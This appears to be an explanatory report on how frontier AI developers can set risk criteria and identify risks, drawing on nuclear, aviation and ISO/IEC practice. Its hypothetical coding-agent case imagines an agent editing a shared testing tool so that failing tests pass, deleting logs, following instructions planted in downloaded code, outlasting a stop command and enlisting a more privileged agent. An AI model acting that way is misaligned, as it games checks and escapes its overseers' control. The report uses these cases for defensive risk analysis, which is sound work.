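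The effect of a numerical risk limit depends on its unit. If a fleet flew 50 million hours a year and just met a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, it would expect one such failure every 20 years. A developer that applied the same number to each conversation would have a much weaker rule. If its models held a billion conversations a day, the limit would allow a catastrophe every day. For catastrophic risk, an annual limit for the whole company is easier to interpret.

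The UK nuclear industry uses two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. According to Koessler and colleagues, a risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator can usually stop when the cost of a further measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The ALARP principle originated in British health and safety law in 1974.

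Suppose a plant exposes each of 10,000 people to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year. This risk falls between the two limits, and the expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year. A new safety system would halve the risk for 20 years and so prevent one expected death. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the operator could hardly refuse to spend £3 million on the system, but it could reasonably refuse to spend £200 million. If the risk were above the upper limit, the operator could not use cost as an excuse.

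Critics complain that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. It is also difficult to apply to a frontier developer, because the company knows most about what a safeguard would cost and has an interest in overstating it. ALARP still has an advantage over a single limit, because it requires developers to keep looking for affordable improvements after they have met the limit. It needs an upper limit, though, because without one a developer could defend almost any risk by showing that further safeguards were too expensive.

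Koessler and colleagues found three main ways of choosing such numbers. Some regulators looked at the risks people already accept, such as driving. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may explain why so many limit the risk to an individual to 1 in a million a year.

A few regulators systematically compared costs and benefits. Maritime regulators, for example, took aviation as their model, estimated its benefits to society from company revenues, and calculated how much benefit should outweigh one death. This method would suit AI less well because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

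A limit also needs to specify which risks it covers. The US aerospace industry used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is close to their sum. A developer with separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control should also check their combined total. ISO recommends considering how to account for combinations of risks when setting criteria.

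The period and area chosen also affect which risks an assessment covers. A one-year horizon fits a company's planning, but it could miss an attacker who needs several years to develop a weapon. US nuclear regulators count people within one mile of a plant for the individual limit and within 50 miles for the societal one. A frontier developer has no comparable boundary, because people use its models all over the world.

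### Frequency and number of deaths

A limit on the risk to each individual can be met even when a single event could kill many people. If a million people each face a 1 in a million chance of death a year, the expected toll is one death a year. That could come from about one accident a year that kills one person, or from one event every million years, on average, that kills all of them. Many regulators therefore also set a societal limit on the risk of events that kill groups of people.

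An F-N diagram is a graph of such limits. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, usually the frequency of events that kill at least N people. Both axes normally use logarithmic scales, so each step is a tenfold change. The regulator draws a line that slopes downwards, and a risk is acceptable if its curve stays below the line. A developer would need an estimated frequency to compare with the line. A later section discusses these estimates.

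The slope of the line expresses how much stricter the limit becomes as the number of deaths rises. Suppose that a regulator will tolerate an event with 10 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year. A simple rule for larger events is:

tolerated frequency = 0.001 × (10 ÷ N)^a

If a is 1, the tolerated frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. If a is 2, it falls with the square of that number. The results soon differ greatly:

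| Deaths | Frequency if a = 1 | Frequency if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 10 trillion a year |

When a is 1, the deaths multiplied by the frequency always come to 0.01 a year, so the regulator treats a thousand deaths in one event as no worse than a thousand deaths in separate accidents. With a steeper line, the regulator treats a large disaster as worse than the same number of deaths spread out, which is reasonable if a disaster also overwhelms hospitals or destroys institutions.

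Real limits differ even more than these two lines. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey that compared limits for an event with 1,000 deaths. For the transport of dangerous substances, a UK body considered 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, a Swiss office considered 1 in a billion unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion acceptable. Even the stricter line in the example would allow a frequency 100 times what the Swiss office considered unacceptable. A developer that claims to follow "the practice of other industries" therefore needs to name the industry and the country.

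The bottom row of the table shows a problem with extending these lines to catastrophes. No one could demonstrate that an event happens only once in 10 trillion years, since the universe is about 14 billion years old. An F-N line can show how strict a limit follows from a developer's values, but it can't make the developer's estimate more precise, and beyond some point the uncertainty in that estimate matters more than the position of the line.

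A line for one factory also controls only that factory's risk. If ten developers were exactly at the same yearly limit, and their risks were independent and small, the public would face about ten times that limit. Society's limit should therefore be set first and then divided among companies. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits. Until regulators do so, a developer can at least publish its own limit, consult outsiders about it and explain how it allowed for the risk from other developers.

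### Capability thresholds as criteria

The developers' published policies mostly use capability thresholds where an aviation regulator would use a frequency. These thresholds are risk criteria in ISO's sense because the company uses them to judge whether it may proceed. But they describe a property of the model, whereas the limits in aviation and nuclear power describe what could happen to people.

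Of the developers that Ziosi and colleagues compared in 2025, Anthropic was one of the most explicit about how it chose its thresholds. It said it had loosely modelled its levels on US biosafety standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Those standards offer a sensible way to match precautions to danger, but they do not show that a given AI safety level keeps the risk acceptable. Some companies had several levels for each danger, and it was unclear whether the same level meant as much risk in biology as in AI research.

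Under one provider's policy, a model reaches the capability threshold for weapons of mass destruction if its instructions would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. This threshold describes what a model can do, but the policy only implies how much risk the company would accept, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the provider 7% for setting a risk tolerance. The study recommends that companies state the maximum risk they will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity, and keep it separate from the indicators they measure.

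The wording of these thresholds is also a problem. Companies often refer to "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone compared with other sources. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that "meaningful uplift" identifies a real concern but lacks the numerical meaning needed for consistent enforcement. If 10% of novices complete a laboratory task without the model and 13% complete it with the model, two companies with the same written threshold could disagree about whether that uplift is meaningful.

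Koessler and colleagues consider the results of model evaluations much less uncertain than risk estimates, which is a good reason to keep capability thresholds. But they observe that companies setting thresholds seem to focus on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and pay less attention to how likely that harm is. This can make a threshold too strict. A company that overlooked strong access controls or society's defences might withhold a useful model for little gain in safety.

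### Linking capability thresholds to risk

Koessler and colleagues propose that developers use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. The developer would first set this limit by deciding how much harm is acceptable. It would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to an injury or loss, and use it to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level would become the capability threshold, which the developer would mainly rely on for decisions about individual models.

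A developer that sets the limit first can measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, and so avoid spending heavily on a small risk while neglecting a larger one. It also has less room to decide, after seeing an inconvenient result, that the risk was acceptable. Because the limit applies to harm, the developer remains free to replace safeguards, which may soon be out of date.

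The main objection is that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to support the proposal. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is divided between companies, which know about their models, and governments, which hold much of the intelligence about attackers. A firm limit may also tempt a company to produce a low estimate. One countermeasure is to have different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, such as acquiring and releasing a biological weapon, so that no assessor controls the final number.

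For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them for now. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or run further tests. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too loose, if the capability has substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This flexibility is realistic given the quality of the estimates, but it gives the company an excuse to disregard any estimate it dislikes. The company therefore needs to justify each decision to override an estimate and have it approved, just as it does when it changes the criteria.

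Campos and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement. The developer sets a risk tolerance, which is much the same as a risk threshold, and translates it into pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator measures a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a stated level, the control indicator must reach its own stated level. If it can't, the developer pauses development until it can.

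In a fictional example, a company whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The risk tolerance (the 1% limit), the risk indicator (the Cybench score) and the control indicator (the security level) depend on one another, so any two determine the third.

A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose that the only danger is theft of the model, and that thieves would have a 40% chance of causing the damage:

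chance of damage in a year = chance of theft in a year × 0.4

To stay below 1%, the developer must keep the yearly chance of theft below 2.5%. If a more capable model raises the thieves' chance of success to 80%, the developer must either keep the chance of theft below 1.25% or limit the model's capability. It could not release the stronger model with the same security and still claim to meet the 1% tolerance.

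This method shows which assumption an assessor should question. The relationship is only as reliable as the risk model behind it, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge that establishing such numerical links remains challenging. In the meantime, they allow developers to describe the harm in words and quantify only its probability. One of their examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. The format is useful, but a 10% limit would be far looser than aviation standards allow.

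Later work suggests that numerical criteria are more practical in some areas than in others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) bases its proposed limits for misuse on expected harm and maps indicators such as benchmark scores to the parts of a risk model. For biology, it finds the evidence too limited to support a numerical floor.

Despite this finding, a developer still has to state how much biological risk it would accept. That limit is a value judgement, which people can make before they have good data. When evidence is thin, it is hard to work out which capability level corresponds to the limit, so a cautious developer would set the capability threshold well below its best guess. Setting it too high could lead to many deaths.

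### Marginal risk and the baseline

Developers often ask how much risk a model adds, known as its marginal risk. In 2025 OpenAI's policy used the term explicitly, and both OpenAI and Meta considered a risk under their policies only if it was "net new". A reasonable argument for this is that withholding a model prevents very little harm if it repeats dangerous information that anybody can already find in a library.

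A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline, which is the situation the company compares it with. Developers have used human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models as baselines. The same model could add a large risk compared with a world without advanced AI and almost none compared with a rival's model released the week before. A claim of "no significant marginal risk" therefore has little meaning unless the company names the baseline.

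A company should also express the increase in risk in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, doubling a risk of 1 in a billion adds much less risk than raising a risk of 1 in 100 by a tenth.

If a company resets its risk baseline with each release, the total risk can rise steadily even though every release stays within the company's limit. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 before any of the company's models exist. The company allows each new model to raise that chance by at most 1 in 10,000, compared with the chance when its previous model is in use. Ten releases in a row could each add exactly that amount, doubling the yearly chance to 2 in 1,000.

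Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Competition can make it worse, because one developer's release becomes part of the next developer's baseline. Koessler and colleagues also warn against including models that competitors are expected to release in the baseline. Otherwise, each company could behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

European transport regulation uses the GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. If a new train replaces an old one and is at least as safe, the total risk does not rise. But a new AI model often joins older ones without replacing them, and people can keep using any older model whose weights are public. A developer applying the principle would therefore have to compare the total risk before and after a release,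 not just one model with another.

The simplest protection is to fix the baseline at a stated date, such as the day before the company released its first model with a given capability, and add up the increases in risk since then. The developer should also keep a limit on total risk, because even a small addition may be unacceptable when the existing risk is too high. A fixed baseline becomes harder to use over time, since analysts have to estimate what the world would have been like without several years of AI. When they can no longer do so credibly, the developer may need to set a new baseline, but should carry the accumulated risk forward.

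## Choosing assessment techniques and identifying risks

Once a developer has set its scope and criteria, it has to identify the risks it will judge against those criteria. ISO 31000 describes this step briefly and leaves the methods to IEC 31010.

### The structure of IEC 31010

Most of IEC 31010 consists of Annex B, which spends about 80 pages on 42 entries, each covering a technique or a few related ones. The annex sorts them into ten groups by purpose:

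| Purpose | Entries |
|---|---|
| Eliciting views from stakeholders and experts | 5 |
| Identifying risk | 5 |
| Determining sources, causes and drivers of risk | 2 |
| Analysing controls | 3 |
| Understanding consequences and likelihood | 10 |
| Analysing dependencies and interactions | 2 |
| Providing a measure of risk | 3 |
| Evaluating the significance of risk | 5 |
| Selecting between options | 4 |
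| Recording and reporting | 3 |

Annex A has one table that gives the characteristics of each technique in this catalogue and another that matches the techniques to the steps of ISO 31000. Clause 7 covers selection, which depends on the scope of the assessment, the quality of the data and the requirements of the decision.

Much of the information needed to choose a technique comes from the planning stage. IEC 31010 recommends in clause 6.1.1 that assessors establish which decision the work will inform, who will make it, when they need the answer and whether the answer must be a number. A developer can use the steps table to draw up a shortlist, then drop any technique that needs more time, data or skill than it has. If managers must decide by Friday whether to give an AI agent access to more of the company's code, a half-day workshop is possible but a survey of outside experts probably isn't.

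BSI notes that IEC 31010's list of techniques is not exhaustive and that the standard makes no recommendation about how well any technique works in a given circumstance. A developer that reports using "an IEC 31010 technique" has therefore given little evidence that the technique was suitable, and an assessor should ask why the developer chose it. The choice may partly reflect habit, since ISO and IEC list human factors among the influences on how people select and apply techniques.

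### The warning about novel problems

Clause 5 of IEC 31010 warns that conventional techniques "might not be useful or meaningful" for "very novel, complex or challenging issues", where uncertainty is high and there is little experience. This warning matters a great deal for frontier AI. The standard's techniques are most applicable where complexity is moderate and some information exists. In simpler situations, where nothing is new and people understand the risk well, established rules and earlier assessments can settle what to do.

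Where a risk is novel or stakeholders strongly disagree, ISO and IEC suggest using several techniques to gain a partial understanding, then making judgements in light of organisational and societal values and stakeholders' views. Catastrophic risk from frontier AI meets both conditions, since it is novel and experts differ widely about how serious it is.

A partial understanding does not excuse a developer from using the techniques, but it can't support a claim that the assessment found all the serious risks. The advice also gives values a larger role where the evidence is weakest. If the harm would fall on outsiders, a developer that relies only on its own values has followed only part of the advice.

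Using several techniques helps less than it seems to if the same people carry out all of them. If five engineers don't think of an angry customer during a workshop, they probably won't think of one while drawing a diagram either. A developer should vary the participants as well as the methods.

Breaking a problem into parts before deciding that it is too novel for conventional techniques can help assessors find the parts those techniques suit. For example, they work well for checking whether an agent's access permissions work as intended, which is a fairly ordinary engineering question, even though whether the model might deceive its testers is a new one.

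### What Koessler and Schuett recommended

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of methods from other safety-critical industries, Koessler and Schuett (2023) made the most direct attempt to pick techniques for AI developers. They started with the list in IEC 31010 and added methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 techniques, but IEC 31010 already contained most of the popular ones.

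They then removed techniques for any of four reasons. Some covered only business risks, and some neglected rare but extreme events. Others aimed to make people reliable at routine tasks, or dealt with failures of hardware. Among the rest, they gave priority to techniques that handle complex interactions, combine different people's viewpoints and clarify future developments. They generally preferred qualitative methods because the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is so hard to quantify. Ten techniques remained:

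| Step | Technique | What it involves | Advice to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Developing possible futures and examining their risks | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Working backwards from an event to its causes | Recommended |
| Identification | Typologies and taxonomies | Sorting risks into categories | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Causal mapping | Drawing how events influence one another | Recommended |
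| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collecting expert forecasts over several rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Asking how one event changes the chance of others | Encouraged |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Mapping the controls around an undesired event | Recommended |
| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Examining how control of a whole system could fail | Encouraged |
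| Evaluation | Checklists | Putting standard questions to staff before routine decisions | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Ranking risks by consequence and likelihood | Strongly recommended |

STPA is the only one of the ten techniques not in IEC 31010. Some of the others are grouped differently in the standard. Annex B puts checklists with taxonomies under identification and risk matrices under recording and reporting, which suggests that an assessor shouldn't worry much about how a technique is categorized.

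Koessler and Schuett advised developers to use several techniques in any given situation and to hold workshops with people from different parts of the company. They also wanted structures to ensure that the results affect decisions, because assessing risks may be easier and cheaper than acting on the findings. They called the ten techniques helpful but "by no means sufficient", and said developers also need model evaluations.

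Their reasons for inclusion are mostly arguments about fit. The evidence on how well some techniques perform is thin even in other fields. For example, they found no empirical studies of the accuracy of cross-impact analysis. The ranking is best read as informed advice on where to start.

Public evidence of adoption since 2023 is limited. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues describe the application of established risk management and hazard analysis to frontier AI as "comparatively limited". Taxonomies have spread most visibly, through public catalogues such as the AI Risk Repository and the AI Risk Atlas, although a general catalogue is not the same as a developer's analysis of its own systems. The UK government has published AI scenarios. OpenAI consulted professional forecasters before releasing GPT-4, and Google DeepMind researchers published a taxonomy of language model risks,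 but both examples predate the review.

Model evaluation is the practice that developers have clearly adopted, and Koessler and Schuett deliberately left it out of their review. Companies may use many of the other techniques internally without saying so, and an assessor with access to the company can ask to see the worksheets.

### One case for four techniques

The rest of this section uses a hypothetical case in which a developer lets a coding agent work on its internal software. The agent is a model that can read files, write code and run commands without a person approving each step. It is allowed to work only on one repository (the store of code for a single project) and that project's tests. A filter blocks access to anything else, a log records every command, and an engineer reviews each change before it enters the main code. An engineer can also stop the agent at any time.

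The developer wants to know how the agent could exceed its scope and what the consequences might be. Four techniques from IEC 31010 can help, though Koessler and Schuett rejected two of them, structured what-if analysis (SWIFT) and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They thought the fishbone method served much the same purpose as SWIFT while allowing more freedom, and that FMEA was probably too simple for catastrophic risks with many interacting causes.

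They also said that developers should reconsider hardware reliability techniques, such as FMEA, if companies begin to use one AI system to keep another in check. A coding agent under automated monitoring is close to that arrangement. It is also a bounded system with identifiable parts, so it is closer to the kind of system for which IEC 31010 works best.

### Taxonomies and checklists

A taxonomy starts from risks already identified in the company's own records, incident reports or published catalogues. The team groups them into categories that should not overlap and together should cover everything relevant, then looks for empty categories. Strictly, a typology is based on concepts and a taxonomy on empirical data, but in practice people mix the two and use "taxonomy" for both.

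For the coding agent, the team might draw a grid. Three rows give the reason for leaving the permitted scope: an unclear instruction, a malicious instruction planted in a file, or a shortcut the model found by itself. Four columns give what the agent reaches: other code, passwords, the outside network, or the log and filter meant to monitor it. If the team has examples for seven of the 12 boxes, it should work through the other five and either find a risk or write down why there isn't one. For example, if the box for "shortcut" and "log" is empty, the team might consider whether the agent could delete old log files because the disk is full and its tests won't run. That would leave the engineers without a record, even though nobody intended it.

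Researchers at Google DeepMind used a similar grid for accidents involving advanced AI, with sources of misaligned goals on one axis and paths to catastrophe on the other. They found no examples in the literature for some combinations.

The output is a structured list, which the team can turn into a checklist for routine use. Before anyone gives the agent a new task, the team might use the checklist to establish which passwords are stored in the repository and who will review the changes. The checklist can also contain a decision rule, such as "if the task needs network access, ask the security team".

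The main weakness of a taxonomy is that it can look complete when it isn't. If the grid has no column for "other AI agents", the team is unlikely to consider that this agent might ask another one, with wider permissions, to do the work. Koessler and Schuett therefore recommend keeping at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risk and reviewing all such categorisations regularly, for example every three or six months. Taxonomies also take a lot of effort to build, and the one for language models had 23 authors. Another problem with checklists is that busy staff tick the boxes without thinking. Open questions make this harder, but answering them takes more expertise.

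### Scenario analysis

In scenario analysis, a group describes several ways the future could turn out and examines each for risks. The technique requires people with relevant knowledge and a few driving forces, which are the trends or events that matter most. The group combines these forces, writes a short scenario for each combination and discusses what could go wrong in it. Planning a response comes next, but is part of risk treatment.

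The team might choose two forces for the coming year: how much of the company's code the agent can reach, and how closely engineers review its work. With two values for each, there are four scenarios:

| | Engineers read every change | Engineers read a sample |
|---|---|---|
| **One repository** | The present arrangement | Small errors build up in one project |
| **All repositories** | Reviewers fall behind | Errors spread and few people look |

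In the bottom right scenario, the agent's code keeps failing a test, and the agent now has access to the testing tool. It edits the tool so that the test passes. Every other team uses the same tool, so their faulty code passes too. The engineers take the drop in failures as good news, and nobody finds the change for a month.

The scenario is useful because the company could reach it without anyone deciding to. Access grows one request at a time, and reviewers get busier. The team can therefore monitor the time engineers spend reviewing each change as an early warning, since a steady fall would suggest that the company is moving towards this bad scenario.

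Scenario analysis gives no guidance on which forces to consider, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. There is also little evidence that the scenarios come about. A vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is, and the company may prepare for it while neglecting a duller one. Timing is a further difficulty with frontier AI because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, developers often assess models early, while many harms appear only after other companies have built the models into products.

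### Structured what-if analysis

SWIFT is a guided form of brainstorming. It needs a description of the system, a facilitator and people who know how the work is done in practice. The facilitator prepares guidewords, such as "timing" and "amount", and combines them with questions that begin "what if" or "how could". For each answer, the group records the possible causes and consequences, the existing controls and whether it needs closer study.

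A session on the coding agent might produce these questions:

- **Timing.** What if the agent is still running when the engineer who started it has gone home?
- **Amount.** What if it submits 400 changes in one night? The reviewer would probably start approving them unread.
- **Access.** How could it use a password that somebody left in an old file?
- **Source.** What if a comment in downloaded code contains an instruction and the agent follows it?
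- **Stopping.** What if the stop command ends the agent but not the programs it has started?

The last question can reveal problems that a team would miss if asked only "is there a way to stop the agent?", because the team would answer yes and move on. The technique produces a worksheet of such findings, some already settled and others marked for more detailed work.

IEC describes SWIFT as a high-level technique that can be used alone or to make a more detailed method, such as FMEA, more efficient. It works at the level of a system or subsystem, so it can overlook a fault deep in one component. If the guidewords don't cover other agents, the workshop could miss the same risk that the taxonomy missed. A session can also fail because participants withhold what they know. For example, a junior engineer might know that reviewers skip long changes but not want to say so in front of the head of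 the review team.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

FMEA starts from the parts of a system. The team lists them, states what each is supposed to do and asks how it could fail to do it. It then records the effect of each failure, both nearby and on the whole system, and usually the causes and existing controls. The inputs are a reliable description of the parts and, ideally, the findings of an earlier SWIFT session. The output is a worksheet like this one:

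| Part | Possible failure | Nearby effect | Wider effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access filter | Treats a link to another repository as part of the permitted one | The agent edits the wrong code | Faults reach other teams' products |
| Command log | Drops entries when the agent runs many commands at once | The record is incomplete | An action outside the scope goes unnoticed |
| Human review | The engineer approves a long change unread | A harmful change enters the main code | Other teams build on it |
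| Stop control | Ends the agent but not its programs | The programs keep running | The company wrongly believes it has contained the problem |

A variant called FMECA also ranks the failures by how critical they are. One common method scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to give a risk priority number. Suppose that the team scores the log failure at 4, 6 and 5, and the stop failure at 10, 2 and 4:

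log failure: 4 × 6 × 5 = 120

stop failure: 10 × 2 × 4 = 80

The log failure ranks first, even though the stop failure has the highest possible severity, because multiplying the scores can move the worst outcome down the list when it is rare. This might be sensible for a photocopier, but a developer whose system could cause a catastrophe should separately review every failure with the highest severity, whatever its combined score.

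A deeper limitation of FMEA is that it can miss harm that occurs when every part works. Suppose the agent has permission to write tests, and the company's release system automatically runs all tests with access to every repository. The agent writes a test that changes code elsewhere. The filter worked, because the agent edited only a permitted file, and the release system also worked as designed. No row of the worksheet describes a failure, yet the agent has exceeded its scope. Koessler and Schuett prefer causal mapping and STPA for catastrophic risks because of interactions like this, and a developer that relies on FMEA should add at least one of them.

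### Fixed lists and open search

All four techniques can identify risks that nobody expected, whereas most frontier safety frameworks begin with a short, fixed list of severe risks.

A short list of risks lets developers build good tests for a few dangers and lets outsiders compare the results between companies. It also directs effort towards the risks that could kill the most people. An open search may turn up hundreds of possible risks, many of them trivial, and it has no natural end. A company that treated them all equally would probably do worse than one that concentrated on biological weapons and cyberattacks.

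But the list also determines what the company notices. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many companies' frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as helping with weapons or automating AI research. Some also cover propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, such as hiding its abilities or undermining safeguards. The frameworks are less systematic about a model's affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do) and the setting in which people use it.

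A test of whether the coding agent's model can automate AI research would give the same result whether the agent had access to one repository or to all of them, but the risk would be very different. A developer using only a capability threshold might therefore see no reason to reassess the risk when somebody widens the agent's access.

Incident records can extend the list, and ISO/IEC 23894 recommends drawing on reports about similar systems. Ziosi and colleagues caution that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may reflect public attention more than likelihood or severity. The databases also can't include events that have never happened.

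A developer should treat the fixed list of risks as a minimum and run an open search alongside it. It also needs a rule for moving risks from the search to the list. For example, any finding with a plausible path to mass casualties could go to the people who maintain the framework, who would have to add it or explain in writing why not. Without such a rule, the open search may not change what the company tests.

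### Red-teaming and threat modelling

Threat modelling, a technique from computer security, identifies who or what could cause harm, what they could reach and by which route. For the coding agent, the valuable targets include passwords, the release system and the log. The possible sources of harm are an outsider who plants instructions in downloaded code, a careless employee and the agent itself. The team may find routes it has not considered in a catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS, which lists attack tactics against AI systems.

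FMEA tends to treat failures as accidents, whereas threat modelling considers an intelligent attacker who will look for the one repository where the filter is weak and try it repeatedly. But threat modelling can miss harms if the team assumes that all harm is intended. The agent in the earlier example edited the testing tool only to finish its task.

In red-teaming, people try to make the system fail. Testers might plant an instruction in a file, or give the agent a task that it can't complete within its scope and see what it does. They may discover a route that no workshop would have produced, such as the agent leaving a request in a shared file that another agent then carries out. Koessler and Schuett observe that companies use the term both for attacks on their own security and for attempts to draw harmful output from a model, so an assessor should find out which meaning a developer intends.

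Red-teaming counts as risk identification only if the testers are free to look for new problems. Testers told to measure how often the agent escapes by a known route are doing risk analysis, which is also useful but won't identify new risks.

A red team that finds nothing provides limited reassurance, particularly if it had three days and an attacker would have a year. Similarly, Ziosi and colleagues warn that assessments may give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than it would have in later use. The developer should therefore record the testers' time, access and tools along with their findings.

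### Recording the risks set aside

Risk identification at a frontier AI developer produces more candidate risks than the team can study, so the team has to set some aside. If it keeps no record of them, an outsider can't distinguish a risk that the team examined and dismissed from one that nobody thought of, and the team itself may not remember a year later.

The usual place for the results is a risk register, which lists each risk with its causes, its likelihood and what the organisation is doing about it. Ziosi and colleagues add that it should document the scope, the assumptions, the methods of identification and the changes between versions. A developer can extend the same practice to rejected candidates with a short entry for each:

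- **Risk considered:** the coding agent copies files to a server outside the company.
- **Found by:** threat modelling session, 4 March.
- **Reason for setting it aside:** the agent's machine has no connection to the outside network.
- **Evidence:** the security team tried to connect from that machine on 6 March and failed.
- **Reopen if:** anyone gives the machine network access or moves the agent to another machine.
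- **Approved by:** the head of security, who does not manage the coding project.

The "reopen if" line shows that the entry depends on a fact that could change. When an engineer asks for network access in June, somebody can search the register and find that granting the request would remove the reason for dismissing the risk.

A developer can reasonably set a risk aside if it duplicates another entry, has no plausible path to harm, or falls outside the scope. The entry for an out-of-scope risk should name who is covering it. Low likelihood is not a good reason to set a risk aside at this stage, because a catastrophe can matter even when it is very unlikely. Such a risk should stay on the list until the developer has analysed it and compared it with the criteria.

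A developer may have to keep parts of the record confidential, since a detailed account of how a safeguard could fail would help an attacker. It could still publish which methods it used, how many risks it considered and its general reasons for setting some aside. It could also let an outside assessor read the full entries.

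## Estimating likelihood and severity

Once a developer has a list of identified risks, it can begin to analyse them. In clause 6.4.3 of ISO 31000, ISO recommends that the analysis consider how likely events and their consequences are, how severe the consequences would be, how causes connect and how the risk changes over time. It should also consider how well existing controls work and how much confidence the results deserve. (IEC 31010 has its own clause 6.4.3, on monitoring, so the number alone can mislead.)

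Developers can easily neglect how well their controls work and how confident they should be in their estimates. A developer that lists a filter among its controls also needs to know how often the filter fails. Two teams might both put the failure rate at 1 in 1,000, but a team that ran 50,000 trials should be more confident in that number than a team that guessed. ISO and IEC distinguish natural variability, as in throwing dice, from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. Most of the uncertainty about an AI catastrophe is probably a lack of knowledge, although nobody can remove much of it quickly.

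The analysis can be qualitative, quantitative or a mixture. ISO notes that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences would be severe. It suggests that a combination of techniques generally gives more insight. It also recommends telling decision-makers about disagreements, biases, assumptions and exclusions that may have influenced the result. For example, the people deciding on a release should know if three of the developer's eight experts think a risk is a hundred times higher than the others do.

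### From a test result to a risk

Developers mostly analyse risk by running model evaluations, which measure capability. OpenAI's safety report on o1, for example, contained many measurements of the model's biological capabilities. But it did not translate them into real-world risk, as Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

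Suppose that 30% of novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help and 20% complete it without. To turn this result into a yearly risk, the developer also has to argue for answers to four questions:

1. How many people would try to cause harm in a year?
2. How many of them would get the model's help despite the safeguards?
3. How much would that help raise their chance of completing the whole plan, including the steps the test left out?
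4. How much harm would a success cause?

The test gives part of the answer to the third question. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how developers should fit evaluation results into a wider model of the risk.

The measurement can also be too low or too high. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) stresses that evaluations establish only a lower bound on what a system can do, because failing to draw out an ability doesn't show that it is absent. A simplified test may also be much easier than the real task, so a high score can overstate the danger.

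### Bow tie analysis

A bow tie is a diagram of one undesired event, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and the controls in between. The coding agent from the previous section, which may edit only one repository, can serve as an example. A team would draw the diagram as follows:

1. Write the event in the middle: "the agent changes another team's code".
2. List the causes on the left, such as an unclear instruction, a malicious instruction planted in a file, or a shortcut the model found by itself.
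3. Draw a line from each cause to the event and mark the controls that should prevent it, such as the access filter and human review.
4. List the consequences on the right, such as a lost day of work or a faulty product.
5. Mark the controls that should limit each consequence, such as tests and the ability to restore the old code.
6. For each control, note what could defeat it and who maintains it.

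The last step does the most to address ISO's point about the effectiveness of controls. In this example, human review appears on all three lines on the left. A manager who counts the marks would see three barriers, but all three depend on the same engineer, whose fatigue could weaken them all at once.

Koessler and Schuett recommended the technique because it is simple and focuses on controls. It is a good way to explain a risk to a board. But because it treats each line separately, it doesn't clearly show when several things have to go wrong together.

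### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree shows how combinations of causes can lead to an undesired event, called the top event. The analyst starts with the top event and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient.

Suppose the top event is a harmful change by the coding agent entering another team's code. An AND gate joins the three things that must happen in the same week: the agent attempts such a change, the access filter fails, and the reviewer misses the change. The filter fails if it misreads a link or if somebody has switched it off, so an OR gate joins those two causes.

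The team then estimates the chances. In this invented example, the agent attempts a harmful change in 20% of weeks, the filter misreads a link in 2%, somebody switches it off in 3%, and the reviewer misses the change in 10%. If the causes are independent:

chance that the filter fails = 1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = about 0.05

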